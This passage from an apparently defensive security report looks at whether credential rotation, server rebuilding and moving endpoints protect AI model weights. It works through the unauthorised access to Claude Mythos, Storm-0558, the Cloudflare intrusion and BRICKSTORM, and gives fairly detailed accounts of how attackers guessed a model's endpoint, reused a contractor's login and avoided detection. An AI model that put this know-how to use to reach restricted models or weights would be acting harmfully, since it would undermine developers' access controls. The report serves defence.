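| 4 hours | 5 | 12 terabytes |
| 1 day | 1 | 2 terabytes |

The loading speed is only an example, and a company could load the weights faster by keeping a copy on each machine. But a one-minute cycle is clearly too expensive when every spare server contains costly AI chips. Rebuilding every four hours or once a day looks affordable, although it would barely hinder an attacker who can return in a few seconds.

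A company could rebuild a server when there are signs of an intruder instead of on a fixed schedule. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) treats this decision like a factory owner's choice of when to replace a worn machine, and uses a second controller to decide how many copies of the server to keep. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares a full reset, which may interrupt every user, with narrower responses such as stopping one program that the intruder depends on. Both approaches could avoid many unnecessary rebuilds, but they would lose SCIT's main advantage, which is that it works against an intruder nobody has noticed.

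Even a clean inference server needs permission to read the weights, and another system has to grant that permission automatically after every rebuild. An attacker who controls that system, or who has stolen a credential for the place where the company stores the weights, can copy them without touching an inference server. Frequent rebuilding may also help to hide such a theft. A fleet of 100 servers with a one-hour exposure time reads 4,800 terabytes of weights a day, so one more two-terabyte read would barely change the total. To detect the theft, the company would have to monitor who reads the weights as well as how much they read.

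SCIT makes more sense for the machines in front of the inference servers, such as web servers, login servers and request gateways. They handle short requests and hold no weights, so they can restart quickly. An intruder who needs an hour to get from a web server to something more valuable would struggle if the company rebuilt that server every few minutes. But rebuilding it doesn't remove an intruder who has already moved to a machine that isn't regularly rebuilt.

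### Non-persistence in official guidance

NIST has adopted the general idea under the name non-persistence. Control SI-14 in the fifth revision of SP 800-53 (2020), NIST's catalogue of security measures for US government systems, calls for chosen parts of a system to start in a known state and shut down after each session or at regular intervals. Optional additions address some of SCIT's weaknesses. One requires the software and data for each refresh to come from a trusted source, and another requires connections to close once they are no longer in use. NIST left SI-14 out of its standard baselines, the sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an agency has to decide whether to add it.

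SP 800-172 (2021) has the narrower purpose of helping government contractors protect sensitive information from advanced persistent threats. It recommends refreshing systems from a known, trusted state and, as a separate requirement, making changes so that they operate somewhat unpredictably. NIST does not set an interval for the refresh, so a contractor could satisfy the wording by rebuilding its servers every hour or only once a year.

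## The Claude Mythos access of April 2026: can moving endpoints hide a model?

A company can keep changing the address where users reach a model, hoping that outsiders will not find it. In April 2026 a small group reached an unreleased Anthropic model partly by guessing its address, so the incident is a useful test of what changing the address could prevent.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic shared it with 11 launch partners and about 40 other organisations so that they could fix their own systems first, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

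### What Anthropic confirmed and what a source said

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person and some documents. Slashdot reprinted more of the report under the same title. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. They guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said details of the format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers with training.

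The group also needed permission to use what it found. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through work for a contractor. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* interprets Bloomberg's report to mean that this person was Bloomberg's source. If so, the source knew the events first-hand but also had reason to make them sound harmless. The source said the group had asked Mythos for things like simple websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

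Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had detected no breach beyond them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Its statement did not confirm the guess, the link to Mercor or the access to other models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it could use Mythos but not of how it found the model.

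Nobody has reported a theft of the weights. People with this kind of access send prompts and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. A rival can still train another model to imitate the answers, a method called distillation.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. In June the White House ordered the company to limit Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, to US citizens. One person quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said this was partly because the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal to fix a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order.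 Two weeks later the government let the company supply Mythos to some "trusted" US firms, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos* (2026).

The suspicion is weak evidence that a state reached the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that the government's grounds for the suspicion were unclear. Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved or how it got in, so no public evidence connects it to the Discord group.

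### How an endpoint can move

The simplest way to move an endpoint is to change its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network, or its port, the number that identifies a service on that machine. A web service can instead put a long random string in each URL and stop accepting that string after a few minutes. In either case, the company needs a directory where authorised users can look up the current endpoint.

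*Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses*, by Green, MacFarland and colleagues, calls this directory the mapping service and lists seven properties that such a scheme needs. Three concern movement. The moves must be unpredictable and timely, as in any rotation, and must draw on too many addresses for an outsider to try them all. Another three concern access. Each client needs its own authorisation, which nobody else can share, authorised clients must always be able to get through, and the company must be able to cut off one client without disturbing the rest. Finally, the directory must be able to tell trustworthy clients from untrustworthy ones.

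Green and colleagues compared four designs, including one from their own group that uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. When a client looks up the server, the directory picks a random address for that client and keeps it open for about five seconds. Anyone who tries another address, or arrives late, reaches a dead end or a decoy machine that records what they do. This keeps out most programs that scan the internet for vulnerable machines, because they never look up an address. But the directory gives an address to any client that requests one, and Green and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a legitimate client from an attacker who requests an address and uses it immediately.

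Another design, MT6D, has no central directory. The client and the server calculate the current address from a shared secret key and the time, so an outsider without the key cannot follow the changes. In one experiment, the address changed every 10 seconds. The key is itself a credential, and an intruder who steals it can calculate every future address until the company replaces it.

### Why movement adds little against guessing

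In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight argue that movement often helps much less than one would expect. They studied programs protected by a random secret, such as the positions in memory where the code is stored. They assumed an attacker who already knows a flaw in the program but can exploit it only by learning or avoiding the secret. They asked how much a defender gains by changing the secret repeatedly instead of choosing it once.

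The answer depends on the type of attack. The last column below applies their categories to a model's endpoint.

| Attack | How it works | Benefit of changing the secret | Equivalent for an endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | The attack does not depend on the secret | None | Copying weights from storage without using the endpoint |
| Deputy | The attacker gets the system itself to apply the secret | None | Asking the directory with a valid login |
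| Brute force and entropy reduction | The attacker guesses, or finds an attack that works for many values | At most doubles the time | Trying likely names |
| Probing | One request reveals the secret and another exploits it | Some, if the secret changes between the two | Reading the address in an error message |
| Incremental | The attacker learns the secret in pieces | Possibly large | Mapping a network one machine at a time |

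Changing the address before every guess roughly doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs. Suppose there are N possible addresses. If the company picks one at random and keeps it, an attacker who never repeats a guess is equally likely to find it on any attempt from the first to the Nth, so the search takes (N + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the company picks again at random before every guess, the attacker cannot rule out any address. Each guess has a one-in-N chance, so the search takes N guesses on average. With 1,000 addresses, that is 500.5 guesses for a fixed address and 1,000 for a moving one.

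The company can move less often than that and still get most of this small benefit. If it picks a new address after every k guesses, the attacker needs N − (k − 1)/2 guesses on average. With 1,000 addresses and a move after every 100 guesses, that is about 950 guesses.

Increasing the number of possible addresses helps far more than moving the endpoint. One extra random letter in a URL multiplies N by 26. IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, typically gives a single network 2⁶⁴ addresses, and Green and colleagues calculate that trying them all would take over 500 years at a billion per second. At that rate, an attacker would take about 290 years on average to find a fixed address and about 580 to find one that moves constantly. A company with that many addresses to choose from does not need to move its endpoint to defeat guessing.

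Movement is more useful when an attacker learns the secret piece by piece. Evans and colleagues take the example of a four-byte key that an attacker can find one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 1,024 guesses, even though there are 4.3 billion possible keys. If the key changes after every 100 guesses, the attacker has to find all four bytes within 100 guesses. This succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts, so the attack takes about 110,000 guesses on average. If the key changes after every four guesses, the average rises to about 17 billion. At 1,000 guesses a second, the first attack takes about two minutes and the second takes more than six months. Evans and colleagues consider the slower schedule ineffective, and the faster one would use too many resources for most services.

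They also warn about combining defences. Suppose an attacker needs one of 1,000 addresses and one of a million access codes. If the server reacts differently only when both are right, there are a billion combinations to try. But if the server asks for a code only at the correct address, the attacker can find the address first and then the code, which takes at most 1,001,000 guesses. A hidden endpoint should therefore respond to a wrong code exactly as an unused address would.

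### What a moving address would have changed

The Discord group may have had only a few dozen plausible addresses to try, because Anthropic had just announced the model's name and the group reportedly knew the format of earlier addresses. If there were 50, moving the model randomly among them before every guess would have raised the average number of guesses needed from 25.5 to 50. A randomly generated address would have stopped the guessing altogether, even if it never changed.

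Random addresses can still leak, and then it matters how often they change. According to Bloomberg's source, the group used bots to search websites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, for details that AI companies had posted. If an employee accidentally publishes a permanent address, it works for anyone who finds it, but an address that expires after five minutes will probably be useless by the time someone does. But the Mercor breach reportedly revealed a naming format, and changing an address doesn't help if the next one follows the same format.

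Even an unguessable address that changed every few minutes might not have kept the group out, because one member had a valid login. If the directory gave the address of every model to anyone with a valid login, that person could have asked for the current address. In Evans and colleagues' terms, this is a deputy attack, and moving the endpoint doesn't protect against it.

The directory could instead have checked whether that contractor had permission to use Mythos. But the server that runs Mythos could make the same check whenever it receives a request, and then it wouldn't matter who knew the address. It is not publicly known whether the contractor's permission covered Mythos, or whether the vendor's system checked permission for each model. If the permission did cover Mythos, neither check would have stopped the contractor.

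A directory would have made it easier to notice that several people were sharing one login. Suppose it gave each client a separate address that expired after an hour. Over the two weeks before Bloomberg's report, the contractor would have had to request 336 addresses to keep access open continuously. Anthropic could have looked for connections to those addresses from computers other than the contractor's. The group could have avoided this check by sending all its prompts through the contractor's machine.

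The number of legitimate users makes the directory's task harder. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people could use Mythos through the partner companies and considered a leak almost inevitable. If 3,000 people had access and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of sharing that access, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95 percent. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could breach the model, China must already have done so, but he offered no evidence beyond the comparison.

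### An intruder already inside the network

A thief who wants the weights has to get further than the Discord group did. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that in October 2026 outside researchers from Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software. The researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach source code or model weights, that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity, and that it closed the access the same day.

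Moving internal addresses would make such an intruder's search harder in some ways. Employees often paste links into chat messages, and those links would stop working once the addresses changed. An intruder without access to the directory would have to scan the network, which is easy to detect if most addresses lead to decoys. Detection matters more than movement, which only doubles the average search time. On an internal network with 65,536 possible addresses, an attacker who tries 1,000 a second finds a fixed server in about 33 seconds on average and a constantly moving one in about 66.

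An intruder who controls the computer of a researcher with access to the weights does not need to scan for the storage server. After every move, the researcher's programs automatically look up the server's address in the directory, and the intruder's software on the same computer can do the same. As with a captured token, the return time is close to zero, so moving the server every 10 seconds would barely delay the copying.

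Some schemes do not interrupt the copying. In Green and colleagues' DNS design, a device at the edge of the network tracks each open connection and keeps it working after the address changes, because legitimate users would otherwise lose their work. A transfer of weights that started before the move would also continue. The company could close every connection at each move, but this would interrupt legitimate transfers of the same large files, and the intruder could look up the new address in the directory and resume.

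## Microsoft and Cloudflare in 2023: state hackers and credentials that were not rotated

In 2023, state hackers broke into Microsoft and Cloudflare using credentials that the companies had failed to rotate. At Microsoft, a group linked to China used a seven-year-old key to read government email. At Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, an intruder used four credentials that staff had overlooked while replacing thousands of others. Neither case involved model weights.

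### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to an online service, the login server issues a token, which the person's browser shows to other servers in place of the password. The login server signs each token with a secret signing key, and any other server can use the matching public key to check that the token is genuine. As Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains, this means the servers don't have to share a constantly updated list of valid tokens.

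Someone who steals a signing key can make tokens for any account the key covers without knowing anyone's password, whereas a stolen password opens only one account. The tokens may expire quickly, but the thief can keep signing new ones. The main public report on the Microsoft intrusion, the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), compares such keys to a cloud company's crown jewels.

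### How an old consumer key opened government email

Microsoft had one login system for consumers and another for businesses and governments. It had automated key rotation in the business system and planned to do the same for consumers, but its staff still replaced the consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage that it linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. A key from 2016 that it had intended to retire in March 2021 stayed active, and no automatic alert warned staff about the age of keys still in use.

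A consumer key should only have worked for consumer accounts. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place to help developers whose applications served both kinds of customer. A server using the combined list had to check which system a key belonged to as well as whether the signature was valid, but Microsoft's standard software library checked only the signature. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail system's developers assumed the library made both checks when they switched to the combined list in 2022. From then on, a token signed with the 2016 consumer key could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, the email service Microsoft sells to organisations.

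The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, started using the key by May 15, 2023. They may have started earlier, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the hackers deliberately limited the number of victims to reduce the risk of detection.

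The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On June 15 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence, which few of the other victims had. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen ordinary logins or broken into people's devices. It did not discover until June 26 that they were signing their own tokens.

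Microsoft invalidated the key at about this time. The Board dates this to June 24, two days before the discovery, so the exact order is unclear. By June 27 Microsoft had also cleared the stored data that might have kept forged tokens working in other systems. Storm-0558 tried to sign new tokens with the invalidated key and failed, and almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes. The Board does not report that any of these attempts succeeded. Revoking the key therefore seems to have shut out a capable state group, but by then the group had had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

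### How the hackers got the key

It is not known how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable. In that account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory that wrongly included the key. Staff then moved the snapshot to the ordinary corporate network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account.

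Microsoft corrected this account in March 2024 because it had never found a snapshot that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that staff had mistakenly let the key out of the protected environment. The investigation was continuing in September 2024, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) still described only the routes that the company "suspect[s]" the hackers used.

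Microsoft does know that Storm-0558 was in its corporate network between April and August 2021. It believes that the group had earlier compromised the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer new corporate credentials, and the engineer used them on the compromised computer. The hackers captured a token there and logged in as the engineer. Issuing new credentials did not help because the hackers already controlled the computer where the engineer used them.

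### What rotation would have changed

The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued rotating by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys. If the hackers copied the key once, in 2021, rotation would probably have stopped them from using it to read this email. More than 20 months passed between the end of their known stay in the network and the first known use of the key, so even yearly rotation would have made their copy useless.

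Retiring the 2016 key on time might not have been enough. If Microsoft's crash theory is right, the snapshot dates from April 2021, a month after the planned retirement. It would then have contained the replacement key, and Microsoft would have had to rotate that key too before 2023.

The hackers may also have had a way to take keys repeatedly, in which case they could have stolen each replacement. The Board suggests monthly rotation as an example, but a month is long enough for much of this theft. The State Department told the FBI that the hackers had been in its mailboxes from June 13 to June 20, and an intruder who took a new key on the first of the month could do the same before the next rotation. The value of rotation in this case thus depends on whether the hackers got the key by luck or had a method they could repeat, and the public evidence does not settle that.

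Some of the Board's other recommendations would help even against a thief who has the current key. One is to give each token a unique number and record it in a database when the token is issued, as Google does for many of its tokens. A forged token has no matching record, so the server can reject it even if its signature is valid. However, servers then have to check a shared database, which signatures were meant to make unnecessary, and the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins. The Board also recommends separate keys for separate customers, so that a stolen key opens only one organisation's mailboxes.

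### Four missed credentials at Cloudflare

Cloudflare did rotate its credentials. In October 2023 hackers broke into Okta, which runs login systems for other businesses, and obtained some of Cloudflare's credentials. On October 18 Cloudflare found someone using a stolen token in its own Okta system. The next day Okta told its customers about the breach and advised them to rotate their credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*. Cloudflare (2023) announced on October 20 that its rapid response had protected its customers' information and systems.

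Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials that had leaked, but it missed one access token and three service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of people. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas), Cloudflare's own account of the intrusion, says staff wrongly believed these four were unused. The intruder began trying them 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the first attack.

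| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 14 | The intruder fails to log in to Okta and Cloudflare's dashboard but gets into an isolated cloud environment. |
| November 15 | The intruder uses the token and a service account to reach the internal wiki and the database of software bugs. |
| November 16 | The intruder creates a new account that looks like an ordinary employee's. |
| November 17 to 20 | The intruder stays away, apart from apparently checking that the access still works. |
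| November 22 | The intruder installs Sliver, a remote-control program, and gets into the store of source code. |
| November 23, 16:00 | An automated alert reaches the security team. |
| November 23, 16:35 | The team disables the stolen service account that has administrator rights. |
| November 23, 17:23 | The team finds and disables the account that the intruder created. |
| November 23, 21:31 | The team blocks the intruder's known internet addresses. |
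| November 24, 10:44 | The intruder is active for the last known time. |
| November 24, 11:59 | The team removes Sliver. |

The intruder viewed only 36 of about two million bug reports and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages, but chose them carefully. The searches included words such as "secret" and "token", and some of the reports described how Cloudflare rotates its secrets and how it had responded to the Okta breach. The intruder also copied 76 of 11,904 source code repositories to the compromised server, most of them related to backups, remote access, logins and the management of Cloudflare's global network. Cloudflare could not tell whether the copies had left its network, so it assumed they had. It judged that the intruder worked for a state and wanted lasting access to its global network.

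A shorter intrusion would have reduced the theft in this case. The intruder did not reach the source code until November 22, so if Cloudflare had cut off all of the intruder's access the day before, it would have lost some internal documents but no code.

By late November, however, finding every foothold was harder because the intruder had added new ones. The intruder had created an account on November 16 to keep access in case Cloudflare disabled the stolen one, and Sliver provided another way in. The intruder's activity continued for 18 hours after the security team disabled the stolen service account. Replacing the four credentials in October would have prevented all this.

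Prince and colleagues attribute the limited damage to access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys, which stopped the intruder from reaching other systems. The October rotation may also have helped, since thousands of the stolen credentials no longer worked, but the published account does not separate the two effects.

### The cost of replacing everything

On November 27, Cloudflare began a much larger clean-up, which it called "Code Red". Staff replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network. The intruder had also tried and failed to reach a new data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare sent the equipment there back to its manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

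The emergency work lasted until January 5 and involved a large part of the technical staff. If a company repeated it every quarter, at 39 days each time, the work would fill 43 percent of the year. That is a pessimistic estimate for routine rotation, because much of Code Red was investigation and repair. But it shows how much work complete coverage can take when a company has to find and replace everything in a hurry.

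Ordinary rotation can also go wrong. On March 21, 2025, Cloudflare engineers were replacing a storage service's credentials and accidentally installed the new ones on a test version of the service. They then deleted the old credentials, which the live service was still using. For 67 minutes, customers could not save anything to the service and about 35 percent of attempts to read from it failed, as Jones describes in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*.

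An outage like this raises the penalty for each reset, and in FlipIt a higher penalty gives the defender reason to reset less often. Microsoft stopped rotating entirely after its own outage in 2021. Cloudflare kept rotating but changed the procedure. Its staff now use a tool with built-in safety checks and confirm from the logs that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one. Better records of which credentials were in use might also have prevented the mistake in 2023, when staff thought four active credentials were idle.

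### Missing 4 credentials out of 5,000

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise* says Cloudflare missed 4 out of more than 5,000 credentials. That combines two events. The figure of 5,000 comes from Code Red, and Prince and colleagues say only that the four were among thousands. The numbers are still useful as an example, because replacing 4,996 of 5,000 credentials would be 99.92 percent coverage and would still leave four that work, when an attacker needs only one.

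The danger depends on how many of the credentials the attacker has stolen. If the company misses 4 at random, the chance that the attacker holds at least one of them is:

| Credentials stolen, out of 5,000 | Chance that at least one still works |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 500 | 34% |
| 2,500 | 94% |
| 5,000 | 100% |

An attacker who steals a few passwords from one employee's computer will probably lose them all in such a rotation. An attacker who steals an entire credential store, as state hackers did in the BRICKSTORM intrusions, will almost certainly keep some access. Cloudflare's case was close to the bottom row, because the four credentials it missed were among those that had leaked.

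To have a 95 percent chance of missing none of the 5,000, a company could overlook no more than about one credential in 100,000. Repeating the rotation would help if the mistakes were random. A second round that also missed 0.08 percent would leave only a 0.3 percent chance that any of the original four survived both. But Cloudflare overlooked all four for the same reason, and a second rotation based on the same belief would have missed them again.

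Credentials that seem unused are easy to leave out of a rotation, but they should be the simplest to deal with. A company can disable them without interrupting anyone, unless something still uses them, in which case it will stop working and reveal the mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 51 percent of the connections between an average organisation's online software and outside services are inactive. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company had shut down 1.4 million unused applications by July 2026. It puts Microsoft's progress in stopping credentials from working across the boundaries between its systems at 98.7 percent, which leaves a small gap even at a company that has made this a priority.

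### Replacing everything at once

Coverage also depends on the order in which a company replaces its credentials. In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful access token from Trivy, a free program that checks other software for security flaws. Its maintainers rotated their credentials on March 1 but did not replace all of them. On March 19, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a harmful version of Trivy. They got back in on March 22, after the maintainers thought they had contained the attack, and published two more. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives this timeline and links the attack to a group known for theft and extortion, so this case is not evidence about state hackers.

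Trivy's maintainers took several days to rotate their credentials. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* notes that during this time the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as the maintainers created them. If they did, replacing every credential would not have removed the attackers, because they would have stolen some of the replacements.

Companies often keep the old and new credentials valid at the same time to avoid an outage. In Cloudflare's storage rotation in 2025, both sets were valid for 48 minutes. This overlap is harmless if nobody has stolen the old credential. During an intrusion, it may give the attackers enough time to steal the new one, so the company may have to cut off all access at once and accept that some services will stop.

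### Credentials that expire by themselves

A company can avoid much of this work by using short-lived credentials. For example, a program that needs access to a storage server requests a token from an issuing system. That system checks which program is making the request and which machine it is running on, then returns a token valid for perhaps an hour. The token expires automatically, so nobody has to find it on a list, and the program requests a new one.

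A one-hour token soon expires even if staff forget about it, whereas a forgotten password or permanent token keeps working. If the four credentials that Cloudflare overlooked had been one-hour tokens, they would have expired almost four weeks before the intruder tried them. Aqua Security began moving away from long-lived tokens after the Trivy attacks, and Microsoft aims to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that its systems manage automatically.

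An hour may still be too long to protect model weights. At the loading speed assumed earlier for an inference server, a thief with a captured token could copy a two-terabyte model to another machine inside the network in ten minutes, then send it out slowly from there without the token. Cloudflare's intruder also gathered the source code on a compromised server first. The Board recommends binding each token to a particular request or connection, so that it fails if used elsewhere. As with NIST's hardware keys, an intruder on the right machine could still use the token.

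### The issuing system as a target

Short-lived tokens also make the issuing system more valuable to attackers, because anyone who controls it can create new tokens at will. Storm-0558 created its own tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. Expiring every Microsoft token after five minutes would not have stopped the hackers, because they could keep signing new ones with the key, which had been valid for seven years. At an AI company, a thief with the equivalent key could pose as any server that has permission to read the weights.

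State hackers know how valuable login systems are. The security industry links Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft from RSA, in which hackers took the secret keys behind the login codes that tens of millions of people used. Google investigated a 2009 campaign by a group with ties to Storm-0558 and found that the hackers had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and where companies kept the keys.

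Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that sign tokens without releasing the key, and now rotates the keys automatically. It also moved the signing service for consumer accounts to virtual machines with extra memory protection. By November 2025, it had done the same for about 95 percent of the signing machines for business accounts.

The length of time hackers spend in the network matters more when the signing key is kept in hardware. Storm-0558 could sign tokens on its own computers without returning to Microsoft's network. If the key cannot leave the hardware, hackers must stay inside the signing service and request each forged token from it, so removing them stops them from making more. Tokens they already have still work until they expire or the company cancels them, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

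A company that uses a supplier's system to issue credentials cannot decide how well that system is protected. Cloudflare's trouble, for example, began at its supplier Okta. Microsoft reported in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) that a state group called Storm-0940 had used an AI agent to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attack let the group misuse application credentials in many organisations' Microsoft 365 systems. Even an AI company that rotates its own credentials perfectly can lose control of them through a supplier that issues or stores them.

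## BRICKSTORM: state intrusions that lasted more than a year

At Microsoft and Cloudflare, replacing the right secret in time would probably have shut the hackers out, but not if they had controlled the machine that stored the replacement. Hackers linked to China have been taking control of such machines since at least 2024 with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets them operate a machine remotely. The published reports describe stolen email, source code and passwords but do not mention model weights.

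Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, began responding to these break-ins in March 2025. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to UNC5221, a group with suspected links to China, and to closely related groups. Most victims were law firms, technology companies, online software providers and outsourcing firms. The law firms had information on US national security and trade. The software providers offered a way into their customers' systems, and the technology companies had source code that the hackers could search for zero-days.

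The hackers stayed for an average of 393 days before anyone noticed. Assured (2025) compares this with 11 days for the average cyberattack, though part of the gap is probably because extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid. The average covers only detected intrusions. In many cases the victims no longer had logs from the time of the break-in, so Mandiant could not tell how the hackers had got in.

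### An intrusion of almost 17 months

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) with the National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The report attributes the intrusions to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state and describes one victim in detail. On April 11, 2024, the hackers entered through a web server that already contained a hidden program for controlling it. CISA could not determine how or when the program got there. The same day, the hackers reached a domain controller, a server that checks logins on a Windows network, and copied its database of accounts.

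On April 12 the attackers reached a second domain controller deeper inside the network. They copied the login of an outside company that managed the victim's IT systems from its database, and used it to get into the server that controls the victim's virtual machines. They had installed BRICKSTORM there by the end of the month. They also took cryptographic keys from the victim's identity server, which issues login tokens for other services. They still had access on September 3, 2025.

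The hackers therefore had access for about 510 days. Changing passwords every 90 days would have meant five changes in that time, although the victim's actual policy is not public. The hackers took about a day to get from the web server to the second domain controller, so even a weekly reset would most likely have come too late to stop them.

### Beneath the monitored servers

Many network appliances, such as firewalls and the devices that let staff connect from home, cannot run the security software that companies usually install on laptops and servers to watch for suspicious programs. According to Yoder and colleagues, companies often have no complete list of these appliances and do not collect their logs centrally. The hackers put BRICKSTORM on such appliances, probably used it to capture passwords, and then moved to the systems that manage and run virtual machines, most often VMware's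 vCenter and the host computers it controls.

A virtual machine's disk is normally a file on its host, and its memory is part of the host's memory. Someone who controls the host can therefore copy both without logging in to the virtual machine. In at least two of Mandiant's cases, the hackers copied entire servers that held credentials, such as domain controllers and password vaults. Security software inside the original servers could not detect anybody reading the copies. In an example log from Mandiant, the hackers deleted a copy less than half an hour after they began making it.

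An AI company may use different management software from these victims, but some system has to start its servers and give them their data. An inference server that runs as a virtual machine holds either the weights or a credential for fetching them, and an intruder who controls the host may be able to copy either one. Processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory make this harder.

### What a reset would do

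The effect of a reset depends on whether the hackers have only a stolen secret or also control the management software.

| Reset | Hackers with only a stolen secret | Hackers who control the management software |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a password | Lose that login | Keep access and can capture the new password |
| Rebuilding a virtual server | Keep access if the new server accepts the old password | Keep access and can copy the new server, with any secrets stored on it |
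| Replacing an identity system's keys | Can no longer forge logins with the old key | Keep access and can copy the new keys if they are stored on a virtual server |

In one of Mandiant's investigations, the hackers altered vCenter's login page to record usernames and passwords. An administrator who changed a password would have given them the new one at the next login. Yoder and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity, though that would not remove hackers who already controlled the server behind the login page.

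Self-cleansing systems rebuild virtual servers every few minutes, which removes software hidden inside them, but these hackers were in the management layer underneath. Rebuilding the management server would remove BRICKSTORM from it. However, the hackers typically used one copy of BRICKSTORM for most of their work and kept two or more other compromised appliances as backups. They could return through one of those with a password they already had.

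Replacing the identity system's keys would have the largest immediate effect, because tokens signed with the old keys would stop working everywhere. In the intrusion CISA described, this would have made the stolen keys useless. But the hackers also controlled the software that manages the virtual machines, so if the identity server was one of those machines, they could have copied the new keys too. Keeping the keys in separate hardware, as Microsoft now does, would at least prevent hackers from copying them this way.

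### New flaws in 2026

Google now uses the name ARMORY CASTLE for UNC5221, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026). In late August 2026 the group began using a zero-day in BeyondTrust Remote Support, an appliance that IT staff use to repair computers remotely. Greig (2026), in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day*, reports that the hackers found a way to take every credential the appliance stored. They could also change files that survive restarts and configuration resets, so resetting the appliance might not have removed the hackers. BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw on October 15.

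By then the group was also exploiting a second zero-day, in vCenter itself, as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) describes. That flaw let the hackers bypass the login and gain administrative control, so changing the administrators' passwords would not have kept them out. They had been using the flaw since early September, and VMware released a patch on November 19. A company that reset its credentials every week would have done so about 11 times in that time.

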